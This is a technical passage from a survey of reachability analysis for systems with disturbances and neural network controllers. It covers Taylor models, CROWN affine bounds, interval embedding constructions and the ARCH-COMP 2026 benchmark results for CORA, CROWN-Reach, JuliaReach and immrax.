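To include a constant but unknown disturbance w in a Taylor model, the program adds w to the state with the equation dw/dt = 0. The initial value of w then becomes one more variable of the polynomial.

This does not work if w can change, because the added variable stands for a single number for the whole run. A disturbance that may change at every moment has infinitely many independent values, and a polynomial has only finitely many variables. Adding a new variable at each step would cover disturbances that are constant during each step but not those that vary within one.

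Chen's solution is to replace w with its whole interval W in the Picard operator. For

dx/dt = −x + w,  w in [−0.1, 0.1],

the polynomial can stay x₀(1 − t + t²/2). Over a step of 0.1, the integral of w lies within ±0.01 however w varies, so the remainder has to cover this amount too. A guess of ±0.0114 passes, which is about 54 times as large as the remainder without a disturbance. The proof works as before. For each particular history of the disturbance, P maps the tube into itself, so the tube contains the corresponding solution.

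The bound is somewhat loose, since the disturbance can move the state by at most 0.0095 in that time. CORA treats a varying disturbance, like its linearisation error, as an unknown input to a linear system. Althoff considered this an advantage over the Taylor-model methods of 2013.

A more accurate method comes from work on differential inclusions, equations that give a set of possible velocities instead of a single one. In *A higher order method for input-affine uncertain systems*, Gonzalez, Geretti and colleagues (2023) replace the disturbance during each step with a simple function such as a₀ + a₁t, and treat a₀ and a₁ as ordinary variables of the Taylor model. For every real disturbance, some choice of a₀ and a₁ leads to nearly the same state at the end of the step, and the program adds a proven bound on the difference.

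With two such numbers per disturbance, the error in a single step is proportional to h³ if there is one disturbance or if the disturbances are added to the equations. If several disturbances are multiplied by functions of the state, the error may shrink only as h². Gonzalez and colleagues believe that the error of Flow* is also proportional to h² per step. Since the number of steps is proportional to 1/h, halving the step would then only halve the total error.

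Every step adds variables, so the tool, Ariadne, regularly moves those with the least influence into the remainder. On ten test systems, its final sets were smaller than those of Flow* in eight cases and larger in one, and Flow* failed on the tenth. With disturbances four times as large, Flow* failed on three systems and CORA on two, while Ariadne completed all ten, though one took 5,032 seconds. At this disturbance level, Flow* gave tighter sets on the four least nonlinear systems: the Lorenz and Rössler systems, a third chaotic system and a voltage converter, though the difference for the converter was negligible.

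### How the tools differ

Flow*, written in C++, computes Taylor models with the Picard test and preconditioning, and can adjust the step size or the degree as it runs. CORA runs in MATLAB and approximates the equations step by step. Gonzalez and colleagues used CORA only as a reference in their comparison because the 2018 version did not round outward, so its results were not fully rigorous. JuliaReach, written in Julia, also uses Taylor models, and Qian and Platzer list it with Flow* and Ariadne among the tools whose results suit their proof format.

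TERA, which Iraky and Sogokon presented in mid-2026, is a free Python framework meant for trying out new methods quickly. It uses the algebra system SageMath for the polynomials and a library with correct rounding for the remainders. Its integration steps follow Berz, Makino and Chen, and it limits the growth of remainders with a later version of shrink wrapping.

TERA took 13 seconds to compute a tight enclosure for a seven-variable model of a biochemical reaction network up to t = 20, from a small starting box. Iraky and Sogokon report no times for other tools on the same computer, so this result does not show how TERA compares in speed. They also mention a twelve-variable quadrotor but give no running time for it.

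Unlike the other tools, TERA can handle unbounded random noise. It combines a Taylor-model flowpipe for the noise-free system with a bound on how far the noise is likely to push the state. For a damped spring with random forcing, it computed a set that contains the trajectories with at least 99.9% probability up to t = 20, and all 2,000 simulated paths stayed inside. TERA does not yet support neural network controllers, but Iraky and Sogokon name such support as a possible extension.

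## Bounding a neural network controller together with the system

Bounding a plant (the controlled system without its controller) and bounding a network are separate tasks, and the obvious way of combining the results ignores that the command depends on the state. Take

dx/dt = x + u,  u = −2x.

Suppose the system is dx/dt = x + u and the controller outputs u = −2x. The controlled system is then dx/dt = −x, so every starting set shrinks as e⁻ᵗ. If x lies in [−r, r] and the controller is bounded separately, the bound on its output is [−2r, 2r], which ignores how u depends on x. At x = r, the bound on dx/dt is therefore r + 2r, and the radius of the box grows as dr/dt = 3r. After one second the box is about 20 times its initial width, while the true set has shrunk to about 0.37 times its initial width.

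This is the dependency effect across the feedback loop, since x occurs once in the plant and once in the controller. The bound allows for a controller that pushes outward at full strength when the state is already at the edge. Jafarpour and colleagues describe this as treating the network as an adversary. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) reports that early tools combining plain interval bounds on a network with a reachability method had large errors, mainly for this reason. In the example, the network's range of [−2r, 2r] is already exact, so the calculation has to record which command goes with which state to get a tighter bound.

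### Straight lines above and below a network

Affine bounds do this with two linear functions,

C₁x + d₁ ≤ N(x) ≤ C₂x + d₂  for every x in a stated box.

CROWN, an algorithm that Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2018, calculates such bounds by first enclosing each neuron between two lines.

Suppose a ReLU neuron receives an input z between −1 and 3. The line through the two ends of its graph, (−1, 0) and (3, 3), lies above the graph. Any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1 lies below it. A common rule chooses slope 0 or slope 1, whichever leaves less area between the line and the graph. Here that is slope 1, which gives

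z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ 0.75z + 0.75.

If the input z to a ReLU neuron cannot change sign, the neuron returns exactly z or 0 and needs no approximation. For tanh and other smooth activation functions, the program bounds the output with tangents and chords.

CROWN then works backward from the output, which is a weighted sum of the last layer's neurons. For an upper bound, it replaces each neuron with its upper line if the weight is positive and its lower line if the weight is negative. The result is a weighted sum of the neurons one layer earlier. CROWN collects the terms and repeats this replacement until only x is left.

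Collecting terms before approximating lets opposing effects cancel. For x in [−1, 1], let h = ReLU(x), and let the second layer compute ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h + 2). Since h is never negative, the result is always (h + 1) − (h + 2) = −1. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 0]. A degree-1 Taylor model propagated forward through the layers represents h as 0.5x + [0, 0.5] and gives [−1.5, −0.5]. CROWN works backward from the output, so the two copies of h cancel and it returns exactly −1.

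To draw the lines, the program needs a range for every neuron's input, which it can get from interval arithmetic or by running CROWN on the earlier layers. Interval arithmetic gives exact ranges for the first layer because each state coordinate occurs only once in a neuron's input. The competition car's network has a single hidden layer, so all 500 input ranges are exact apart from rounding.

CROWN's running time grows as k²M³ for a network with k layers of M neurons each. Doubling the number of layers quadruples the running time, and doubling the width of every layer multiplies it by eight.

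The controller u = −2x can also be written as a small ReLU network,

u = −2·ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x).

For x in [−1, 1], each neuron's input lies in [−1, 1], so the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. If both lower lines have slope 1/2, CROWN gives

−2x − 1 ≤ u ≤ −2x + 1.

These bounds have the right slope but leave a gap of 1 on each side. Lower lines of slope 0 would give −x ± 1, and lower lines of slope 1 would give −3x ± 1. All three pairs are valid, but at x = 1, where the true command is −2, their upper bounds are −1, 0 and −2. A later version, α-CROWN, therefore chooses the slopes by optimization.

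### Substituting the network's bounds on each face

The embedding system needs bounds on the rates only on the faces of the moving box. The interconnection-based construction of Jafarpour and colleagues bounds the controller there too. For the upper face Uᵢ of coordinate i, it calculates an interval N(Uᵢ) of possible commands and substitutes it into the plant's inclusion function:

dbᵢ/dt = upper end of Fᵢ(Uᵢ, N(Uᵢ), W).

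In the one-dimensional example, the upper face is the single state x = r. An exact bound on the controller there gives u = −2r and the true rate, dr/dt = −r. The affine bounds above, scaled to a box of radius r, are −2x ± r. With these, the command on the face is at most −r, so the box stays the same size, which is still much better than growing at a rate of 3r.

Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023), in *Interval Reachability of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, compared three ways of bounding the network:

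- "global" uses the network's range over the whole box for every face;
- "hybrid" runs CROWN once on the whole box and evaluates the resulting lines on each face;
- "local" runs CROWN separately for the faces.

On the face x = r of the example, neither neuron's input can change sign, so the local version is exact. For ReLU networks, the local box provably lies inside the hybrid box, and the hybrid box inside the global one.

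They tested the three versions on a model of a vehicle steering around an obstacle. Its neural network controller had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and was trained on 1.3 million examples of a conventional controller's decisions. The hybrid and local boxes were similar in size and much smaller than the global ones. The hybrid version took about as long as the global one, while the local version was much slower because it ran CROWN once per coordinate at every step.

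Affine bounds on the network's output over a box also hold on any part of that box. A program can therefore run CROWN on a few large pieces of the state space, cut these into smaller pieces for the plant calculation, and reuse the network bounds on each smaller piece.

### Combining the slopes first

A face fixes only one coordinate, so the interconnection-based construction can still treat the others as unrelated in the plant and the controller. Jafarpour and colleagues illustrate this with

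dx₁/dt = −2x₁ + x₂,  dx₂/dt = x₁ − 2x₂ + u,  u = −3x₁ − 3x₂.

The box with x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1] has its upper face in the second coordinate at x₂ = 1.

| Treatment of the controller | Terms in dx₂/dt on the face | Largest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Range over the whole box | x₁ − 2 + [−9, 9] | 9 |
| Interconnection-based | x₁ − 2 + (−3x₁ − 3), with the two x₁ terms bounded separately | 3 |
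| Interaction-based | −2x₁ − 5 | −1 |

The true face moves inward, but only the last calculation shows this. The plant contributes x₁ and the controller contributes −3x₁, so the net effect is −2x₁. The interconnection-based construction adds the magnitudes of the two coefficients, 1 and 3, and gets 4 instead of 2.

The same difference determines for which boxes a method can prove that no state ever leaves. The interaction-based construction proves this if the box's half-width in x₁ is between 0.5 and 2.5 times its half-width in x₂. The interconnection-based construction succeeds only up to 1.25 times, and using the controller's whole range never succeeds.

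For a nonlinear plant, the interaction-based construction uses the cornered form. Let a be the lower corner of the state box and p a lower bound on the network's output. Leaving out the disturbance, the mean value theorem gives

f(x, N(x)) = f(a, p) + A(x − a) + B(N(x) − p),

where A and B are average derivatives that lie within the Jacobian bounds. Since x − a and N(x) − p are never negative, replacing A and B by their largest possible values A₂ and B₂ gives an upper bound. If B₂ is positive, the program next replaces N(x) by its upper line:

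f(x, N(x)) ≤ f(a, p) + A₂(x − a) + B₂(C₂x + d₂ − p).

If B₂ is negative, the program uses the lower line. In either case, x now has a single coefficient, here A₂ + B₂C₂, in which the effects of the plant and the controller can cancel. The program substitutes the range of x only after this step. Expanding around a corner makes this possible because the signs of x − a and N(x) − p are known. If the expansion were around the centre, x − c could have either sign, so no single end of the derivative bound would be right for the whole box.

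If the plant is linear, the interaction-based box always lies inside the interconnection-based one. For nonlinear plants, either box can be tighter, because A₂ and B₂ may be well above the derivatives that actually occur. Combining slopes does little to tighten the bounds for the competition's car, because the equations for its heading and speed, where the commands enter, contain no state coordinate that could cancel against a command.

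### The vehicle and the platoon

Jafarpour and colleagues compared the constructions on a vehicle with four state variables, whose heading and front-wheel command enter the same sine and cosine. The network had two hidden layers of 100 ReLU neurons and imitated a controller that avoids a circular obstacle of radius 2. Each position coordinate started within 0.05 of its central value, and the heading and speed within 0.01. The calculation covered 1.5 seconds in 12 steps.

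Bounding the network over the whole box was the fastest method and the least accurate. The interconnection-based construction was more accurate and only slightly slower. The interaction-based construction was much slower because it needs Jacobian bounds. It was more accurate at first but became less so later, which the paper attributes to those bounds getting worse. Intersecting the two enclosures at each step worked better than using either alone. Widening one variable at a time in the Jacobian bounds made the interaction-based boxes much tighter, with little effect on the running time.

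The platoon experiment tested how the methods handle systems with many state variables. Each vehicle moves in a plane and has four state variables. A network with two layers of 100 ReLU neurons steers the leader, and every other vehicle follows the one in front by a simple tracking rule. A disturbance of up to 0.001 acts on each acceleration. The table shows how many seconds each method took to bound 1.5 seconds of motion. POLAR and JuliaReach are two of the polynomial-based tools discussed below.

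| Vehicles | States | Interconnection | Interaction | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 9.4 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 14 | 13 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 43 | 60 |
| 20 | 80 | 1.0 | 9.7 | 316 | no result |
| 50 | 200 | 2.4 | 46 | 4,256 | no result |

With 200 states, POLAR took 71 minutes and the interconnection-based construction took 2.4 seconds. The polynomial tools were solving an easier problem, because their versions of the model left out the disturbance and the limit on acceleration. The interaction-based boxes were generally tighter than the interconnection-based ones, but their computation time grew faster with the number of states.

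The experiment shows that these methods can handle large plants, but it doesn't show whether they can handle large networks, because the platoon has the same single network at every size. The experiment also used Euler's method to integrate the embedding system, with no reported bound on the integration error, so the computed boxes are not strictly guaranteed to contain the reachable sets.

Three benchmarks from the 2022 competition gave a more mixed picture. The times are again in seconds.

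| Benchmark | Network | Interval method | POLAR | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 ReLU layers of 20 | 0.40 | 1.4 | 0.26 |
| Spacecraft docking | tanh, with two layers of 256 | 0.24 | 44 | not attempted |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA) | 3 ReLU layers of 20, tanh output | 5.6 | 0.14 | 0.69 |

The interval method performed clearly best on the docking problem, which has the largest network. For TORA it was 40 times slower than POLAR and needed two redundant variables, expansions around four corners, and the intersection of both constructions. It could not verify the competition's other benchmarks because the excess built up over their long time horizons.

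### Commands held between readings

The face-by-face argument assumes that the controller responds at every instant. Under sample-and-hold, a state now on the upper face may have been elsewhere when the controller last read it, so the current command may differ from the one the controller would compute for the current state.

Suppose the controller u = −2x reads the state every 0.1 seconds. Starting from x₀, the state after one period is

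1.105x₀ − 0.210x₀ = 0.895x₀,

where the first term comes from the plant and the second from the held command. A program that stores the command only as an interval has to add the sizes of the two effects, so the radius grows by a factor of 1.315 per period. After ten periods, the box is 15.5 times as wide as at the start, although the true set has shrunk to a third of its width.

Jafarpour and colleagues extended both of their constructions to held commands. They describe the extension as straightforward for the interconnection-based construction, but the interaction-based one needs a bound on the additional error. Their group's current tool, immrax, supports only continuous feedback, as Sasaki and colleagues note, so it analyses the competition's benchmarks without held commands.

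Taylor models handle held commands more directly. If the program writes both the state and the command as polynomials in x₀, the two terms above combine automatically. The polynomial for the next reading is also in x₀, so the relation between the command and the state carries over to the next period. This method requires a polynomial for the network.

### Passing polynomials through the network

The earliest tools of this kind fitted one polynomial to the whole network by sampling its inputs. Wang and colleagues write that this approach could not handle more than a few dimensions. Later tools work through the network layer by layer. For each neuron, they compute a weighted sum of the previous layer's Taylor models, using the usual rules for such models, and then apply the neuron's activation function to the sum.

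Verisig 2.0 (2021) bounds the controller and the system together when the network's activation functions are differentiable, as tanh is. ReLU has a corner at zero, so it has no Taylor expansion there, and its expansion around z = 0.5 is the polynomial z, which is wrong by 1 at z = −1. Smooth activation functions can also be hard to approximate this way if a neuron's input varies widely. For example, the Taylor series of tanh around zero converges only for inputs within about 1.57 of zero, because tanh has poles in the complex plane.

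POLAR (2022) replaces the Taylor expansion of the neuron's curve with a Bernstein polynomial, which works for any continuous curve. The table shows how different replacements for ReLU affect the two-neuron version of u = −2x for x in [−1, 1]. The last column gives the resulting upper bound on dx/dt = x + u at x = 1.

| Replacement for ReLU(z) | Bound on u | Rate at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Range, [0, 1] | [−2, 2] | 3 |
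| Line, 0.5z + [0, 0.5] | −2x ± 1 | 0 |
| Bernstein quadratic, (z + 1)²/4 + [−0.25, 0] | −2x ± 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Fitted quadratic, 0.5z + 0.5z² + [0, 0.125] | −2x ± 0.25 | −0.75 |
| Exact | −2x | −1 |

The quadratic terms of the two neurons happen to cancel here, but in most networks they remain, and the polynomial can then match the curvature of the controller's output. Remainders stored as plain intervals never cancel. For example, if a neuron sums 100 inputs with weights of ±0.1, and each input has a remainder of ±0.01, the sum has a remainder of ±0.1, whatever the signs of the weights. To reduce this growth, POLAR keeps remainders in symbolic form through the linear operations.

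POLAR-Express, the 2023 successor, handles ReLU faster and more precisely and processes neurons in parallel. Wang and colleagues tested it against six other tools on systems with up to 12 state variables, and report that it was the most efficient and gave the tightest sets. One competitor combined Flow* with α,β-CROWN, another descendant of CROWN, but passed only the network's output range to Flow*. The comparison therefore shows that keeping the feedback relation helps, but not whether polynomials keep it better than affine bounds do.

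The method also works for some controllers that are not networks. *Verification of Autonomous Systems with Optimal Controllers* applies Taylor models to a controller that chooses its commands with a few steps of gradient descent, treating each step somewhat like a network layer. The formulas can become very long. For a cart balancing a pole, the gradient with respect to a single command is a fraction with 31,158 terms in the numerator and 486 in the denominator.

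### How current tools connect the two calculations

The four tools in the 2026 competition were CORA, JuliaReach, CROWN-Reach and immrax, and Sasaki and colleagues describe each one. Verisig 2.0 and POLAR-Express did not take part.

CORA uses polynomial zonotopes for both the plant and the network. It replaces each neuron's curve with a polynomial and a bound on the error, and it can refine these replacements automatically if the result is too loose. Suppose the state is x = α, with α in [−1, 1], and the network is the two-neuron controller. With the fitted quadratic from the table, the pairs (x, u) lie in

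α(1, −2) + β(0, 0.25),  with β also in [−1, 1].

The shared factor α encodes how the command depends on the state, so the set is a narrow strip around the line u = −2x, with an eighth of the area of the box [−1, 1] × [−2, 2].

JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network, so it converts between them at every control period. A zonotope can't represent a Taylor model's nonlinear terms, so the conversion encloses those terms using independent symbols, which makes the set slightly larger. JuliaReach then passes the zonotope through the network, approximating each neuron whose input can change sign by a line plus a new error symbol. Converting the result back to a Taylor model is easy because a zonotope is already a linear polynomial in its symbols.

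Researchers disagree on how much of the feedback relation JuliaReach preserves. Jafarpour and colleagues group it with tools that combine functions for the plant and the controller, while Wang and colleagues group it with tools that mainly bound ranges. Wang and colleagues also put CORA among the tools that mainly bound ranges, because the factors of a polynomial zonotope are not the variables of the initial state.

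CROWN-Reach joins CROWN's affine bounds to the Taylor models of Flow*. This is simplest if the upper and lower lines have the same slope C, so that u = Cx + e for some e between d₁ and d₂. If the Taylor model of the state is p(x₀) + I, then

u ∈ C·p(x₀) + C·I + [d₁, d₂].

This is again a Taylor model in x₀, which Flow* can use for the next control period. CROWN-Reach passes on how the command depends on the state, unlike the combination that Wang and colleagues tested in 2023. If the bounds are too loose, CROWN-Reach splits the set of states and processes the pieces in parallel. The network calculations can run on a GPU, while the Taylor models run on CPU cores.

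*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* uses the same-slope form explicitly and explains why it does not use Taylor models inside the network. Linear Taylor models are often too loose there, as in the example with ReLU(h + 1) − ReLU(h + 2), and higher-degree ones take too much computation. CROWN's backward calculation is often much tighter than linear Taylor models and takes moderately more computation. Before running CROWN, the method encloses any higher-degree terms of the state in an interval, which loses some of the set's curvature.

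immrax uses CROWN in two ways. One is the interval method described above. The other gives both lines the same slope and combines them with the moving polytopes of Harapanahalli and Coogan, whose faces turn with the motion.

For discrete-time models, a program can treat the plant and the network as a single large network. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes how to bound the complete map from one state to the next in this way, which lets terms of the plant and controller cancel within a step. But the method as described encloses the result in a box before the next step, which brings back the wrapping effect.

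### Choosing between boxes and polynomials

The table compares the interval method of Jafarpour and colleagues with the tools that pass Taylor models through the network.

| | Boxes with affine network bounds | Taylor models through the network |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback relation | kept at each instant, then lost in the box | kept as a function of the initial state |
| Main computing cost | running CROWN and, for the interaction-based form, bounding derivatives | storing and multiplying polynomials |
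| ReLU neurons | two lines, or exact if the input cannot change sign | need a special polynomial |
| 200-state platoon | 2.4 or 46 seconds | 4,256 seconds (POLAR) |
| Typical failure | long time horizons | many states or wide layers |

Boxes fail over long horizons because of the wrapping effect, which tighter network bounds cannot remove. For example, a controller may slow a vehicle only near its target, but a box includes every combination of the positions and speeds in its ranges. Splitting, redundant variables and turning faces help, as they do for systems without a network.

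Taylor models preserve these relations but need a polynomial for every neuron. At degree 4, a layer of 500 neurons can have 35,000 coefficients with four state variables and 910,000 with twelve. When the initial set is large, many ReLU inputs can change sign, and each one that does adds to the remainder.

CROWN-Reach combines affine network bounds with Taylor models for the plant. This avoids storing a polynomial for every neuron and still relates each command to the initial state. The approach is weakest when the controller's response bends sharply within the current set. The two parallel lines that bound the response must then be far apart, and the gap between them enters the plant as uncertainty in every control period. Splitting the set narrows the gap, but is practical only if few coordinates need to be split.

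The plant's Taylor models also take a lot of computation for systems with many states, even if the network bounds take little. In these experiments, only the box methods were fast enough to check a platoon of 50 vehicles in seconds.

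## What current tools prove on benchmark systems

Much of the public evidence on what these methods can do comes from ARCH-COMP, the yearly competition that is also the source of the car and robot examples in earlier sections. In 2026 its category for neural network controllers had 12 benchmarks and four tools: CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach. Sasaki and colleagues ran all four on the same 64-core server and chose not to rank them. The teams tuned their tools for each benchmark, and not every team has a result for every benchmark.

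### Adaptive cruise control

In the cruise control benchmark, one car follows another. The position x, speed v and acceleration a of each car obey

dx/dt = v,  dv/dt = a,  da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the acceleration command. The actual acceleration catches up with the command over a second or two, and the last term is air drag. The lead car brakes with c = −2 throughout. A network with five layers of 20 neurons chooses c for the following car every 0.1 seconds, based on that car's speed, the distance between the cars and their relative speed.

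The lead car starts at a position in [90, 110] with a speed in [32, 32.2]. The following car starts in [10, 11] with a speed in [30, 30.2], and both accelerations start at zero. For five seconds, the distance between the cars must stay above

10 + 1.4 · (speed of the following car).

The cars start at least 79 meters apart, and the required gap at that moment is at most 52.3 meters. By a rough hand calculation, braking shortens the lead car's travel by about 21 meters over the five seconds. If the following car held its speed, the cars would still be about 67 meters apart at the end, which is enough. If the network commanded an acceleration of 2 throughout, they would be about 47 meters apart, while the rule would require more than 60. A proof therefore shows that the network doesn't speed up dangerously, but not that it brakes well.

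immrax bounds the actual distance and the required distance separately and checks that the two ranges never overlap. Both depend on the following car's motion, so this ignores a relation between them, but the margin is wide enough to absorb the loss.

All four tools verified the property. JuliaReach took 0.5 seconds, CROWN-Reach 2.9 and CORA 3.2. immrax took 0.12 seconds, but it analyzed a controller that responds continuously instead of every 0.1 seconds.

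JuliaReach used polynomials of degree 5 in time but only degree 1 in the initial state, and it kept degree 1 in the initial state on every other benchmark for which Sasaki and colleagues list its settings. These results therefore did not rely on high-degree polynomials in the initial state. Where linear polynomials gave bounds that were too loose, JuliaReach split the initial set.

### Results on the other benchmarks

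The table gives the time in seconds when a tool verified the property. A dash means that the tool has no result.

| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax (continuous feedback) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), ReLU network | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| TORA, sigmoid network | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| Car (unicycle) | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
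| Double pendulum, "less robust" controller | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
| Double pendulum, "more robust" controller | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Airplane | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Robot and obstacle, standard controller | 412 | 135 | unknown | – |
| Robot and obstacle, robustly trained controller | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
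| Quadrotor | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Cart and pole | 227, smaller initial set | unknown | – | – |

The remaining benchmark, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, runs in discrete time and comes in several versions, discussed below.

### The quadrotor, the spacecraft and the pole

The quadrotor has twelve state variables. Its three position coordinates and three velocities each start within 0.4 of zero, and the other six variables start at exactly zero. A network with three layers of 64 neurons must bring the quadrotor to an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 within five seconds. CORA took 33 seconds to prove this. CROWN-Reach also proved it, but had to cut the initial set into 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 pieces and took 58 minutes, even though it processed the pieces in parallel.

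JuliaReach succeeded only when the six uncertain variables started within 0.004 of zero. This set is a hundredth as wide as the original in each of six directions, so covering the original would take 10¹² boxes of that size. Simulations suggest that the controller is correct on the full set, and insufficient precision is the only cause Sasaki and colleagues give for JuliaReach's failure.

No tool verified the docking benchmark on its full initial set. The spacecraft's own motion is linear, and its controller has two layers of 256 tanh neurons. For 40 seconds its speed must satisfy

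speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 · (distance from the target).

The spacecraft starts with each position coordinate in [70, 106] and each velocity component in [−0.28, 0.28]. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty of the proof to the limit on its speed, the only nonlinear specification in the competition. The initial set also leaves almost no margin. At its closest corner the spacecraft is 99 units from the target, where the limit is 0.403 and the highest starting speed is 0.396. An enclosure that overestimates the speed by 2% near that corner fails to prove the property. JuliaReach could prove it after halving the range of starting velocities, which lowers the highest starting speed to 0.198.

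CORA's enclosure also grew out of control over time, although the simulated runs looked stable. A nonlinear limit on the speed cannot cause this growth. Neither CROWN-Reach nor immrax has a docking result for 2026, although the interval method behind immrax was fast on the 2022 version.

In the cart-and-pole benchmark, the controller has to balance a pole by moving the cart beneath it. The pole can start up to 0.1 radians from upright, and from the eighth to the tenth second the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller issues a command every 0.02 seconds, or 500 in all, while no other benchmark in the competition has more than 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that such frequent commands make the enclosures more conservative, because each one adds another round of approximation.

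CORA verified the cart-and-pole benchmark only after shrinking the initial set to 40% of its width in each of the four coordinates, which leaves 2.6% of its volume. CROWN-Reach returned "unknown" on the full set. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2024) report in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* that one tool, GoTube, verified this benchmark when it was new. They warn that comparing GoTube with the other tools may not be fair, because it is statistical and established the property with 90% confidence.

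### How tools show a violation

A single unsafe run disproves a safety property, so violations are often quick to find. JuliaReach took 0.4 seconds to show that one double-pendulum controller violates its specification, and almost 14 minutes to verify the other.

JuliaReach computes a guaranteed enclosure of the single run from a chosen starting point. If the enclosure leaves the safe set entirely, this proves a violation despite any numerical error. For the airplane, the starting point was the corner of the initial set where every coordinate is highest, and the sideways position left its allowed range within seven control periods, or 0.7 seconds. The same choice for the double pendulum led to a violation within 18 periods of 0.02 seconds. CORA instead searches at random for a run that violates the safety requirement, then checks that run with guaranteed bounds.

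CROWN-Reach finds violations by sampling, and the competition report describes no rigorous check of its simulated runs. A numerical error could produce a false violation if a run only just crosses the limit. This is not a concern for the airplane and the double pendulum, because CORA and JuliaReach rigorously proved the same violations.

The two double-pendulum controllers have different specifications, so the verdicts do not show which controller is better. The "more robust" controller fails, but its specification is stricter. It must keep all four state variables between −1.5 and 1.5, while the "less robust" controller may let them range from −1.7 to 2.

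In the collision-avoidance benchmark, the verdict can depend heavily on which pilot choices a tool checks. Nine small networks produce advice to climb or descend, and the pilot can follow most of this advice with any of three accelerations. The aircraft must stay more than 100 feet above or below another aircraft for ten seconds, whatever the pilot chooses. Tools that can't follow every choice may check only a pilot who always picks the middle acceleration, or one who always picks the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer together.

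| Initial vertical speed (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| −19.5 | verified | verified |
| −22.5 | verified | violated |
| −25.5 | violated | violated |
| −28.5 | violated | violated |

At −22.5, the system is unsafe for some pilots, although it passes with the middle acceleration, the only version JuliaReach analysed. Even at −19.5, the two results don't quite prove safety for every pilot, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closer in one second could lead to more helpful advice in the next.

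### What splitting costs

The competition results show how much work splitting can add. The times are in seconds.

| Benchmark | Tool | Pieces | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | JuliaReach | 12 | 4.1 |
| TORA, ReLU network | CROWN-Reach | 12 | 2.9 |
| TORA, ReLU network | JuliaReach | 240 | 66 |
| Double pendulum | JuliaReach | 72 | 825 |
| Double pendulum | CROWN-Reach | 225 | 67 |
| Robot, robustly trained controller | CROWN-Reach | 25 | 22 |
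| Robot, standard controller | CROWN-Reach | 640 | 135 |
| Quadrotor | CROWN-Reach | 1,024 | 3,466 |

Running time depends on more than the number of pieces. On the double pendulum, CROWN-Reach used three times as many pieces as JuliaReach but finished in a twelfth of the time. CROWN-Reach processes pieces in parallel, whereas JuliaReach's time on TORA is for running all 240 pieces one after another.

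Most of these splits are uniform grids over the initial set, chosen before the calculation starts. This wastes work if only some of the pieces grow, or if they grow only late in the run. *Contraction-Guided Adaptive Partitioning for Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) gives an algorithm that chooses where and when to split as the calculation proceeds.

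At the start of each control period, the program moves every box forward by a fraction of the period, such as a tenth. It measures how much the box has widened and extrapolates that growth to the end of the period. Suppose a box 0.15 wide grows by 4% in the first tenth. At that rate, it would end the period 0.15 · 1.04¹⁰ ≈ 0.22 wide. If the user has set a width limit of 0.2, the program returns to the start of the period, splits the box in half along every coordinate and tries again with the smaller boxes.

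The program also limits how often it runs CROWN, usually the slowest part of the calculation, by reusing the bounds from larger boxes. An error bound explains why both choices matter. Let E(t) be the largest distance, in any coordinate, between a corner of the box and a true trajectory. For a controller that responds continuously,

E(t) ≤ e^(ct) · E(0) + ((e^(ct) − 1)/c) · (p·G + q·D).

Here c bounds the growth rate of the embedding system, G is the largest gap between the network's bounds and its actual output, and D is the uncertainty in the disturbance. The constants p and q measure how strongly the command and the disturbance affect the motion. Splitting a box reduces E(0) with little extra work. Running CROWN again on the smaller boxes reduces G but takes more time, and neither step affects D.

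On the four-state vehicle from the previous section, with commands held for 0.25 seconds, uniform splitting took 4.27 seconds and gave a final box with a volume of 0.803. Adaptive splitting took 3.33 seconds and gave 0.787. A looser width limit cut the time to 2.64 seconds but increased the volume to 0.986. With uniform splitting, running CROWN on fewer, larger boxes cut the time from 4.27 to 1.85 seconds but increased the volume from 0.803 to 1.988.

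The second test used a discrete-time system with two state variables. Adaptive splitting took 0.83 seconds and enclosed the final states in an area of 0.0075. ReachLP, an earlier method, took 3.15 seconds with uniform splitting and gave an area of 0.010. The group's interval method with uniform splitting took 1.47 seconds and gave an area of 0.0090. Much of the advantage over ReachLP therefore comes from the underlying method rather than from adaptive splitting.

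### Different problems under the same name

The results table shows opposite verdicts for the single pendulum because the tools analysed different closed loops. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach held each command for 0.05 seconds, as the benchmark specifies, and proved that the angle is between 0 and 1 from half a second onward. immrax modelled continuous feedback and found a run from the upper corner of the initial set that is still outside this range at half a second. Both verdicts can be correct, but the reversal after such a small change in timing suggests that the margin is thin.

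immrax's result for attitude control is unclear. Sasaki and colleagues list it as falsified in their table of results, but their text describes it as verified. The same contradiction appears a year earlier in the work of Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, whose discussion adds that immrax found counterexamples. The benchmark's description may have contributed to the confusion. It lists a set of states that the system should not reach within three seconds, and then adds: "We want to show that the above specification does not hold." The other three tools verified that the system avoids the set.

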